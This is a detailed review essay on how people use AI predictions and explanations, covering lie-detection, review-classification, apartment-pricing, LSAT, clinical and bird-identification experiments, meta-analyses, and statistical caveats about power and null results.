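Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2026), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, told 373 participants the model's accuracy and the confidence level of each prediction. The participants read ten short accounts of events such as an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline. The model was fictitious, and the researchers made up its predictions so that 54% were right for one group and 89% for the other.

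Each prediction appeared as a position on a scale from −50 (surely deceptive) to +50 (surely truthful), in five bands of confidence. Participants answered on an identical scale, with their answer initially set to zero. The main measure was the distance between the prediction and the participant's answer.

On average, participants placed their answers 19 points closer to "truthful" than the model did when it predicted "deceptive", and 5 points closer to "deceptive" when it predicted "truthful". The gap grew with the model's confidence, especially when it predicted "deceptive", and was larger for the less accurate model. Loconte and colleagues had expected people to stay closer to the more accurate model when it was more confident. They conclude that people are averse to confident accusations of deception.

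This measure alone can't support that conclusion. Someone who ignored the model and always answered +25, meaning "probably true", would never be more than 25 points from a "truthful" prediction. But she would be about 30 points from a hesitant accusation and 70 from a confident one. Her deviations would grow with the confidence of the accusations, even though that confidence had no effect on her answers.

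Real participants took the model's predictions into account. The predictions lay about 25 points from the middle of the scale on average, so the published deviations imply that people with the accurate model answered at about −8 after a "deceptive" prediction and +22 after a "truthful" one. With the 54% model, the averages were about −3 and +17. People moved a long way towards this model's predictions even though they had been told it was barely better than chance, much as Lai and Tan's workers did.

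However, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found that low-confidence recommendations led people to reject even accurate advice.

Participants with the accurate model still did worse than the model alone. Loconte and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5. People with the accurate model reached 0.76, while the model alone reached 0.90. People with the weak model reached 0.57, which was not reliably different from that model's 0.54.

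These figures are AUCs, although the paper's discussion calls them accuracies and the news report *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) describes a "detection rate of 76%". The AUC can fall when people only change how sure they are, without changing any answer from "lie" to "true". Many participants probably did reverse the algorithm's accusations, since their average answer after an accusation was so near the middle of the scale, but the AUC doesn't measure how many.

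### Why people resist

Levine (2014) proposed **truth-default theory**, which holds that people assume others are honest until something, such as a contradiction or a warning, makes them suspicious. The best evidence for it here is that von Schenk and colleagues' judges, without a model's help, accused only 19% of writers even though they knew half the statements were lies.

The theory does less well at explaining why a model's accusation fails to change people's minds. Loconte and colleagues say that warnings from third parties can lead people to abandon the default, and a prediction of "deceptive" seems to be such a warning. They answer that a bare accusation may not give people enough reason to do so. If so, an explanation might help, but their experiment didn't include one.

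A false accusation hurts the accused and can embarrass the accuser. Von Schenk and colleagues' experiment included harm to the accused, but they didn't run a version without it. Across studies, this harm seems to matter little. Kleinberg and Verschuere's instructions mentioned no penalty for writers, and their unaided judges still labelled only about 23% of statements as lies. In von Schenk and colleagues' experiment, people who expected to feel guilty about a false accusation were no less likely to request the prediction, though this doesn't show whether guilt stopped them from acting on it.

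The *Golden Balls* results fit the social-cost account better. Nobody suffers when a viewer predicts that a contestant on an old game show stole, and viewers who saw flags first responded more to "steal" flags than to "split" flags. But viewers also knew there was a large prize for lying, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

**Overestimating one's own skill.** Participants in Loconte and colleagues' study rated the task's difficulty at only 3.6 out of 10, although people usually perform at about chance on it. Those who thought they were better than the model deviated from it more (a correlation of 0.34). However, the researchers asked for this comparison after the task and pooled the two groups, which had been told different accuracies for the model. People told that the model was 54% accurate had good reason both to rate it lower and to deviate more, which would produce some of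 the correlation.

Von Schenk and colleagues similarly found that judges were more likely to request the prediction if they thought the model was better than they were. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, though, people's main mistake was underestimating the model. Viewers in the first experiment only slightly overestimated their own accuracy, expecting to get 56% right and getting 53.5%. In the second, viewers thought about 60% of flags were correct, when 75% were.

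### Compared with the hotel reviews

The last column below shows how much of the gap between people's unaided accuracy and the model's closed when people saw its predictions. For *Golden Balls*, the figures average the two kinds of flagged clip.

| Study and display | People alone | Model alone | People with the model | Distance made up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, label | 51% | 87% | 62% | 30% |
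| Kleinberg and Verschuere, free slider | 50% | 69% | 51% | 5% |
| Von Schenk and colleagues, label shown to all | 46% | 67% | 56% | 49% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, flag before | 52% | 75% | 64% | 52% |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, flag after | 52% | 75% | 55% | 13% |

In these studies, people made some use of a plain label or an early flag, but almost none of an estimate they had been told to adjust. Only the timing of the flags was tested within a single experiment, so the other differences could also come from the tasks or the stakes. For example, a hotel-review worker stood to lose two cents and could not harm anyone else, while the judges in von Schenk and colleagues' study could reduce a stranger's pay.

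The tasks also differ in what the model can detect. Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect that hotel-review models partly pick up whether the writer knows the hotel, which would make fake reviews easier to spot than lies about a person's plans.

None of these experiments can show how people use feature attributions, because none displayed any. People can use a stated accuracy or confidence level to judge how far to trust a prediction, but not to see which words produced it. Kleinberg and Verschuere describe the closest study, Harris (2019), in which people judging hotel reviews saw the predicted label, the review's scores on various word categories, and the average scores for all reviews. The judges were right 95.1% of the time and the best model 94.9%, so it is hard to tell whether the scores helped. The scores also described the review rather than what drove the prediction.

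An obvious next step would be to add highlighted words to one of these experiments. As with the hotel reviews, though, accuracy could rise just because people followed the model more often.

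## Comparing predictions with and without explanations

To measure what an explanation adds to a prediction, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the prediction. In one task in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), people who saw a prediction and an explanation were clearly more accurate than people who had no help. But people who saw only the prediction were also more accurate than the unaided group, and the two assisted groups did not differ measurably. Without the prediction-only group, researchers could have credited the explanations with the improvement.

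Two other papers made this comparison with different tasks and kinds of explanation. All three appeared in final form in 2021 and used models far weaker than today's.

### Incomes, reoffending and reviews

Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 Mechanical Turk workers, each of whom judged 50 descriptions of people. Half of the workers decided whether each person had a high income, and the other half decided whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. For each task, 50 workers had no help, 50 saw a model's prediction and 50 saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a rule listing a few facts that were enough to settle the model's answer, whatever the person's other details were. Workers learned the right answer after every decision.

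The model was right about 84% of the time on incomes and 69% on reoffending. The income task produced the pattern described above, with no significant difference between the two assisted groups (p = 0.28). On reoffending, unaided workers got 63.7% right, and neither the prediction nor the rule measurably improved on that.

Workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, though in a one-step design like this, some of that gap would come from workers who would have given the same answer without seeing the prediction. The rules didn't measurably change how often workers followed either kind. Only 14 of the 200 workers who saw predictions were more accurate than the model on the 50 cases they judged, and 10 of those 14 had seen no explanation.

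Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticized earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, because the model in each was more accurate than the people it was helping. An explanation could raise people's scores just by persuading them to copy the model. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate.

In two of the tasks, workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the model was right on 84% of them. In the third task, workers answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and the model was right on 65%. Each condition had about 100 workers. Those judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, a score they couldn't reach by always copying the model.

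The comparison group saw the prediction and the model's confidence in it, which is a harder baseline to beat than the prediction alone. Other groups also saw an explanation of one of these kinds:

- an argument for the predicted answer only, given as highlighted words in a review or a sentence or two on an LSAT question;
- arguments for the model's top two answers;
- an "adaptive" explanation, which covered the second answer only when the model's confidence was low.

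No kind of explanation measurably improved accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, unaided workers scored 82%, workers who saw the model's prediction and confidence scored 89%, and workers who also saw highlights for the predicted answer scored 88%. The 89% is an example of complementary performance because it is higher than both the unaided workers' score and the model's, but workers reached it without an explanation.

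But explanations did change people's decisions. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, workers who saw an argument for the predicted answer did better when the model was right and worse when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's advice whether or not it was correct.

Book reviews were an exception, where the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 5 points when the model was wrong. Most people could spot its mistakes on those reviews without help, so workers may have learned to trust the model less. These results rest on few cases, because only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 LSAT questions had a wrong prediction.

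On the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights that one of them had picked by hand. These did no better than the automatic ones, so poor explanations may not account for the result. Still, on beer reviews, 70% of workers who saw the hand-picked adaptive highlights called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Showing people the model's arithmetic

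In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) let people see the whole model rather than just explaining single predictions. Across four preregistered experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The simpler version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. A more complex version used eight features.

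Some workers saw a "clear" model, which displayed these amounts, and others saw a "black box" that showed only a price. On the main test apartments, the predicted price was the same in every condition, so any difference in workers' estimates came from the display.

Workers who saw the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed its prices no more closely than workers who saw the eight-feature black box. They should have followed it more closely, since the model's prices were more accurate than their own final estimates.

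To test how people handled a bad prediction, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds $350,000 per bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Seeing that figure was enough for workers to spot the problem, but in three of the four experiments, those who could see it corrected the price less than those who couldn't.

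| Experiment | Workers | What changed | Did workers with a clear model correct the inflated price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Workers first gave their own estimates | No measurable difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the workers saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no measurable difference with it |

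The third experiment also measured the **weight of advice**, which is how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the model's:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

If someone first estimates $800,000, sees the model's prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, they have moved halfway toward the prediction, so they gave it a weight of 0.5. Workers gave the clear two-feature model's predictions about the same weight as those of the eight-feature black box.

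Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. That fits the last two experiments, where giving an estimate first or reading a warning made workers look at the apartment's details. Another possibility is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has already seen. In the first two experiments, workers had to guess the model's price before seeing it. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed well, and because the model's price was too high, their guesses were too. The fourth experiment dropped this step and the difference remained, so anchoring can't fully explain it.

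This evidence covers only one kind of mistake by one simple model, but it shows that an explanation can make people worse at catching an error even when it contains the exact information they need to catch it.

### Explanations from newer models

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations written by language models alongside other kinds of help. Their participants were science and engineering students, who earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

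In the first study, 27 students solved puzzles by choosing the image that completed a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI model's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. For half the session, the answers and written explanations came from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other half, the answers came from a small network trained on such puzzles, and the explanations were heatmaps of the image regions that most affected its answers. The screen showed the AI's accuracy as about 76%.

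| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the prediction | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the model's prediction, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations also did not help students catch the model's mistakes. Cohen and colleagues separately analyzed the 206 trials in which a student had first disagreed with the model. When the model was wrong, students were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the model was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which could be chance.

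The design may understate what explanations can do, because students had already answered each puzzle twice before the explanation appeared and may have made up their minds. Some of the rise in confidence may also have come from having more time, since no group took a third look without an explanation.

The second study avoided both problems by showing students everything at once. It divided 100 students into five groups of 20, and each student solved ten puzzles, chosen so that the model was right on six. Students with no help got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw a prediction scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no measurable differences among them. One of these groups saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap or the model's probability for each option.

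The groups did seem to differ in how well they handled wrong predictions. Cohen and colleagues counted how often students rejected a wrong prediction and found the right answer. Students with written explanations did this 16.2% of the time, and students with probabilities 37.5%. The differences among the four groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). But the groups also solved different puzzles with predictions from different models, so even a significant difference might not have come from the explanations.

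Students did not use all the information in the model's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the students' score would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a computer had accepted the model's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and had otherwise kept the student's answer.

#### Where explanations helped

The third study gave a very different result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. Cohen and colleagues chose six questions that the model got right and four that it got wrong, so its 60% accuracy does not reflect its general ability.

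| Shown with the question | Followed correct advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction + probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Prediction + expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction + language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the language model's explanations did better than every other group, and they were the only group to do better than the model itself. They scored 24 points higher than students who saw only the prediction. Of those points, 16 came from following correct advice more often (0.6 × 26.7) and 8 from correcting wrong advice more often (0.4 × 20).

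The students became better at using good advice and at fixing bad advice, though they still failed to correct more than half of the model's errors. With the hotel reviews, by contrast, the heatmap's gain came almost entirely from people agreeing with the model more.

Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from explanations on LSAT questions. The two experiments differ in participants, questions, models and baselines, since Bansal's comparison group also saw the model's confidence. But Cohen and colleagues gave one of their groups Bansal's expert explanations. That group scored only 7 points above the prediction-only group, and Cohen and colleagues report no significant difference between them. So the different participants probably don't explain the better result, and something about the language model's explanations seems to matter.

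One possible reason is how much the explanations covered. ChatGPT-5 was prompted to comment on each of the four options and say how it related to the argument, so a student who doubted the predicted answer could read about the alternatives and check each comment against the question. Explanations that people can check this way may help more than ones that only argue for the prediction.

With 20 students per group, the size of the effect is uncertain. If every answer were independent, the 24-point lead could be off by about 9 points in either direction, which would still leave a large benefit. The evidence on wrong advice is weaker because it comes from only four questions. Students corrected 38 of 80 wrong predictions with the explanations and 22 of 80 without. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, which is probably a copying mistake, so the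 strength of the statistical evidence for better error correction is unclear.

### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines many experiments to estimate an average effect. Because the experiments use different scales, researchers usually convert each result into a standardised difference such as Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart.

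*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 44 studies from nine papers, according to *Explain To Decide*. As in Alufaisan's results, people who saw predictions with explanations did better than people with no help, but not measurably better than people who saw predictions alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers study explanations less and focus more on questions such as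 how to divide the work between people and AI.

The evidence gives that advice only limited support, because the analysis compares experiments that had explanations with experiments that didn't, and those also differ in their tasks, models and participants. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they say they had too few studies to check.

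Feedback may be one of those things. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same studies to test whether telling people the right answer after each decision makes a difference. It argues that explanations may help people learn when to rely on a model, but that many experiments give them little chance to learn this. A lack of feedback can't be the only problem, though, because workers in Alufaisan's and Bansal's studies got feedback after every case, and explanations still didn't measurably raise their accuracy.

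Two meta-analyses by Haag address the question more directly. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) concluded that people perform better with AI support that includes explanations, but that the explanations are not the main reason. The larger follow-up, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), compared AI support with and without explanations across 7,706 participants and found that explanations added a small gain. The effects were larger in studies with a higher risk of bias from flaws in design or reporting, so the true average gain may be even smaller.

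The newest synthesis seems to reverse the 2024 finding on explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers on generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in 2024, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

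The finding can't establish that written explanations from generative models work better than the highlights and heatmaps of earlier research, though that would fit the LSAT result. It again compares different experiments, and the baseline is people with no AI, so people copying a good model more often could produce the same pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and they did not correct for testing many characteristics at once. They also checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers at each stage.

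Of these analyses, Haag's 2026 comparison comes closest to testing what an explanation adds once people have seen the prediction. It found a small average improvement, which is more than we would expect if people ignored explanations, though the effect could vary widely around that average. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also reports a benefit. Comparisons among clinicians raise separate issues.

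### What a non-significant difference can't tell you

Most of the experiments above found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions with and without explanations. This can mean that the explanations had no effect, or that the studies were too small to detect one. A high p-value is compatible with both, because a p-value only measures how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect.

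Alufaisan and colleagues say that a lack of statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, doesn't explain their result. They planned for at least 80% power to detect a "medium" effect, but that is fairly large in this setting. Scores in the group that predicted reoffending without AI help had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With that much variation and 50 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two groups. If explanations had raised accuracy by 3 points, the study would have had less than a 40% chance of detecting it.

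Cohen's puzzle study had even less power. With 20 students per group and ten puzzles each, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it were about 14 points, and it would miss a real gain of 5 points roughly five times out of six. Cohen and colleagues did no power analysis beforehand and say they interpret their null results cautiously. No added format beat the prediction alone in that study, but explanations could still help or harm by amounts it was too small to detect reliably.

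Bansal's beer-review result is much more informative. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of highlighting the predicted answer, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 2.5 points worse to half a point better. A gain of even one point is therefore unlikely on this task. Researchers can argue that an effect is absent with an **equivalence test**, in which they first decide what size of difference would matter and then show that the interval excludes differences that large. The beer-review result passes this test if only differences of 3 points or more matter.

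Explanations can change people's decisions even when overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow correct advice 2 points more often and wrong advice 10.5 points more often. The gain and the loss are both 1.68 points of overall accuracy, so accuracy doesn't change, but people catch fewer of the model's errors. Bansal and colleagues saw gains and losses cancel in this way on beer reviews and LSAT questions.

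It is also a mistake to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh's fourth experiment, the clear model made people correct the inflated price less, but this difference was not significant among people who saw the warning. Showing that the warning was responsible requires testing whether the difference with the warning was distinct from the difference without it. A rough calculation from the published statistics, assuming similar precision in both groups, suggests that it was for the apartment in the table (p ≈ 0.01). For a second, even odder apartment, it may not have been (p ≈ 0.2).

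As with the hotel reviews, having so few wrong predictions makes it hard to estimate how explanations affect people's responses to them. Recruiting more people only partly solves this. A thousand students answering Cohen's LSAT questions would give a precise estimate of how explanations affect responses to those four errors, but the students might respond differently to a fifth.

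## Experiments that change or falsify the explanation

Lai and Tan's random heatmap was one way to test whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence. Other researchers have replaced sound explanations with empty, random or wrong ones.

### What a bad explanation should do

Suppose three groups see the same correct prediction, one with no explanation, one with a sound explanation and one with a bad explanation. How often each group follows the prediction depends on what people use explanations for.

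| How people use the explanation | Following rate with a sound one | Following rate with a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | Same as with none | Same as with none |
| They respond only to its presence | Higher than with none | Higher by the same amount |
| They use it to check the model | Higher than with none | Lower than with none |

These experiments need a comparison group that sees no explanation. In Lai and Tan's study, people followed the model more often with random highlights than with none, though less often than with real ones. Someone who was checking the model should have become more doubtful when the highlighted words made no sense. Without the no-explanation group, the difference between real and random highlights could have looked like a sign of checking.

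A bad explanation also isn't always a good reason to reject a prediction. If a researcher attaches a random heatmap to an accurate model's prediction, people who reject the prediction will usually do worse. Rejecting a prediction usually helps when the heatmap correctly shows that the model is using irrelevant information, and only this case tests whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes.

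### Explanations that carry no information

In a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people at a library copier to let her go first. When she had only a few pages, 60% agreed if she gave no reason and 94% agreed if she said she was in a rush. But 93% also agreed if she said "because I have to make copies", which gave no new information.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tested whether software could produce the same effect. They asked 30 people with an IT background to use a mock diet app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

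Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten saw real ones that described how the app calculated calorie needs and how certain each recommendation was.

Four people in each of the two groups with explanations chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did. Both groups with explanations also gave higher median ratings on all but one of the trust questions.

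This is weak evidence that empty explanations work. With ten people per group, a difference of four to zero could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.09 by Fisher's exact test, a test for small samples). One of the empty explanations also did make a claim, that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation". All four people who chose the salad in that group said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to this claim.

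The four who chose the salad after seeing real explanations instead cited the app's high certainty. The two groups chose it equally often, but at least some people had read and used the content.

Eiband and colleagues suggest that researchers include a group with empty explanations in future experiments, alongside the usual group with none.

### Heatmaps that miss the face

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a much larger test with 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers, who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most groups saw a neural network's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map. There were three kinds of map:

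- **Sound:** a map from the network that made the prediction. It mostly highlighted the eyes and lines on the face.
- **Spurious:** a map from a different network, which the researchers had trained on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. It often highlighted the background as well as the face.
- **Random:** blobs near the edge of the photograph that had nothing to do with any network.

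The predictions came from the same network in every group, so only the maps differed.

| Shown with the photograph | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | n/a |
| Prediction | 8.4 | n/a |
| Prediction + sound map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction + spurious map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction + random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The network's predictions reduced people's errors, but none of the maps had a measurable effect. Bad maps didn't measurably reduce how closely people followed the network, even on photographs where its prediction was poor. Chu and colleagues suspected that telling people how accurate the network was might have kept them from treating the bad maps as a warning, but removing that information made no significant difference.

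This is the best evidence that an explanation's content can have little effect on decisions, though there may still be a small effect. The errors fall in the order we would expect if better maps helped slightly. The gap between the sound and random maps was 0.7 years, smaller than the differences of about one year that Chu and colleagues planned the study to detect. Their data also can't rule out that random maps moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the prediction, which they acknowledge would be a sizeable effect.

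Some workers noticed that the maps were bad. One wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features" but followed its predictions because the ages sounded mostly right. This was reasonable, since the worker could compare each prediction with the face and the predictions came from the better network. The experiment therefore shows that bad maps didn't deter people from following the predictions, but it doesn't show that people would ignore a bad map when they should reject the prediction.

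### A biased model and a heatmap that exposes it

Jabbour and colleagues tested that situation with clinicians in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. They deliberately built biased models and showed the clinicians heatmaps that revealed the bias.

Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in the study. Each saw up to nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. A vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. Clinicians judged separately how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) had caused the respiratory failure. Accuracy was the share of these judgments that were correct, as The Hospitalist reports.

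Two vignettes came without AI help and measured clinicians' baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, three from standard models and three from biased ones. The remaining vignette included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the models' predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023) describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low density in bones outside the lungs. The standard model's heatmap for a patient with pneumonia highlighted relevant parts of the lung.

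The accuracy figures below come from adding the published changes to the baseline.

| Shown with the vignette | Change from baseline (95% confidence interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model | n/a | 73.0% |
| Standard prediction | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard prediction + heatmap | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
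| Biased prediction + heatmap | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The biased predictions harmed clinicians' performance far more than the standard predictions improved it. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost, and that difference could be due to chance.

This trial directly tests explanations as a safeguard. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic transparent so that clinicians can review it. This protects patients only if clinicians can see from the explanation that the model is relying on something irrelevant, and then give its prediction less weight. The trial gave participants a good opportunity to do this, because the fault was visible in the heatmap and they had medical training. Those who saw heatmaps saw them from both standard and biased models, so they could have noticed the difference.

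The heatmaps raised accuracy by about 2.3 points with the biased models and 1.5 points with the standard ones. If clinicians had used the heatmaps to catch the bias, the first gain should have been much larger than the second, so the trial gives little evidence that they did.

The heatmaps may still have helped. The confidence interval for their effect with biased models runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, and a 7.2-point gain would recover nearly two-thirds of the lost accuracy. According to a copy of the trial's registration on Syfrah, the researchers expected heatmaps to help clinicians *partially* recover. The results are consistent with that, but they rule out heatmaps making biased models harmless.

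Clinicians may also have lacked the background to interpret the explanations. According to Healthcare Dive, nearly 67% didn't know that models could be systematically biased. A clinician who doesn't know this could see highlighted bones and assume the model had found something she had missed. The researchers suggest that clinicians may need training with such explanations, or that text might work better than images.

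### Wrong explanations that mislead people

Wrong explanations seem to do more harm when they make claims about the case itself. In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues describe a bird-identification task that combines right and wrong predictions with right and wrong written explanations. In one example, the model correctly identifies a cerulean warbler, but the explanation describes a white belly and a grey head that don't match the picture. In another, the model wrongly names an American goldfinch, but the explanation correctly describes a small yellow bird with black and white wings.

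The second example shows why a correct explanation isn't always helpful. Its description fits the picture and also makes the wrong answer sound plausible.

The full study, also from 2024, had 136 participants with different levels of expertise. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's wrong explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

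A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that people believed the wrong explanation, though. Suppose the model correctly predicts "cerulean warbler" but the description is wrong. A participant who notices the mistake might reject the prediction and choose a wrong answer. To tell whether people believed the explanation or rejected it, researchers need to analyze correct and incorrect predictions separately and check which answers people chose instead of the model's.

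Another approach is to take the model away and test what people have learned. Spitzer, Holstein and Morrison (2025) did this with a task about architectural styles. Wrong explanations reduced people's accuracy while they worked with the model and made them worse at the task when they later worked alone. Distrust of the model can't easily explain the second result, since there was no longer a prediction to reject. People had probably learned something false from the explanations.

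#### Shuffled explanations of insulin doses

In a similar hospital study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight clinicians, four junior and four more senior, recommend insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes. The clinicians did this first without help, then with the model's dose, and then with the dose and a list of the ten factors that had most influenced it. At least a week separated the stages.

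In the main study of 40 cases, the clinicians' average error fell from 1.01 to 0.89 units when they saw sound explanations along with the model's dose, but this difference could be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

He and colleagues then used ten cases to test faulty explanations. They shuffled the attributions, so that a factor such as blood glucose might appear with another factor's score. Experts checked that none of the resulting items was medically plausible. The doses shown were still the model's own, and nobody told the clinicians that the explanations were fake.

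He and colleagues had found a benefit from sound explanations. With unsound ones, that benefit shrank and in some cases turned into harm, and junior clinicians did worst. But this is weak evidence that the clinicians chose worse doses, because "benefit" was a score that combined accuracy with confidence. A clinician who noticed that the explanation made no sense might have become less confident without changing the dose, which could also have lowered her score.

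The comparison was also small, with at most 80 case reviews, and He and colleagues report no significance test for it. Every clinician went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. The study is a reason to run a larger experiment, preferably one that reports doses and confidence separately.

#### False hints

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which AI advisers argued for true or false claims. When people saw only fixed hints, false claims persuaded them as much as true ones. True claims were more persuasive only when people could talk with the adviser and were already confident in the right answer. Making explanations more persuasive may therefore worsen people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), more persuasive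 explanations increased reliance on the AI, largely when its predictions were wrong.

### When the explanation is all people have

Baer and colleagues show that some people can use the content of a heatmap if they have no other information to rely on, though Chu's results might suggest that people can't use it at all.

Two hundred participants looked at wiggly lines and guessed whether an AI would label each one A or B. The answer depended on whether one stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. Because the rest of the line had similar bumps, people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The heatmap highlighted the relevant stretch in the same way for both labels, so it didn't reveal the answer. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then did 20 without feedback.

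The AI was simulated, which let the researchers control exactly how much of the highlighted area covered the right stretch.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct guesses about the AI's label |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Moving the highlight so that it missed 30% of the right stretch removed most of the benefit, and moving it further made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive.

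Chu's random maps missed the face and barely affected people's guesses. The most likely reason this result differs from Baer's is that Chu's participants, who were guessing ages, could look at the face and the model's prediction, while Baer's had only the line and the heatmap. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

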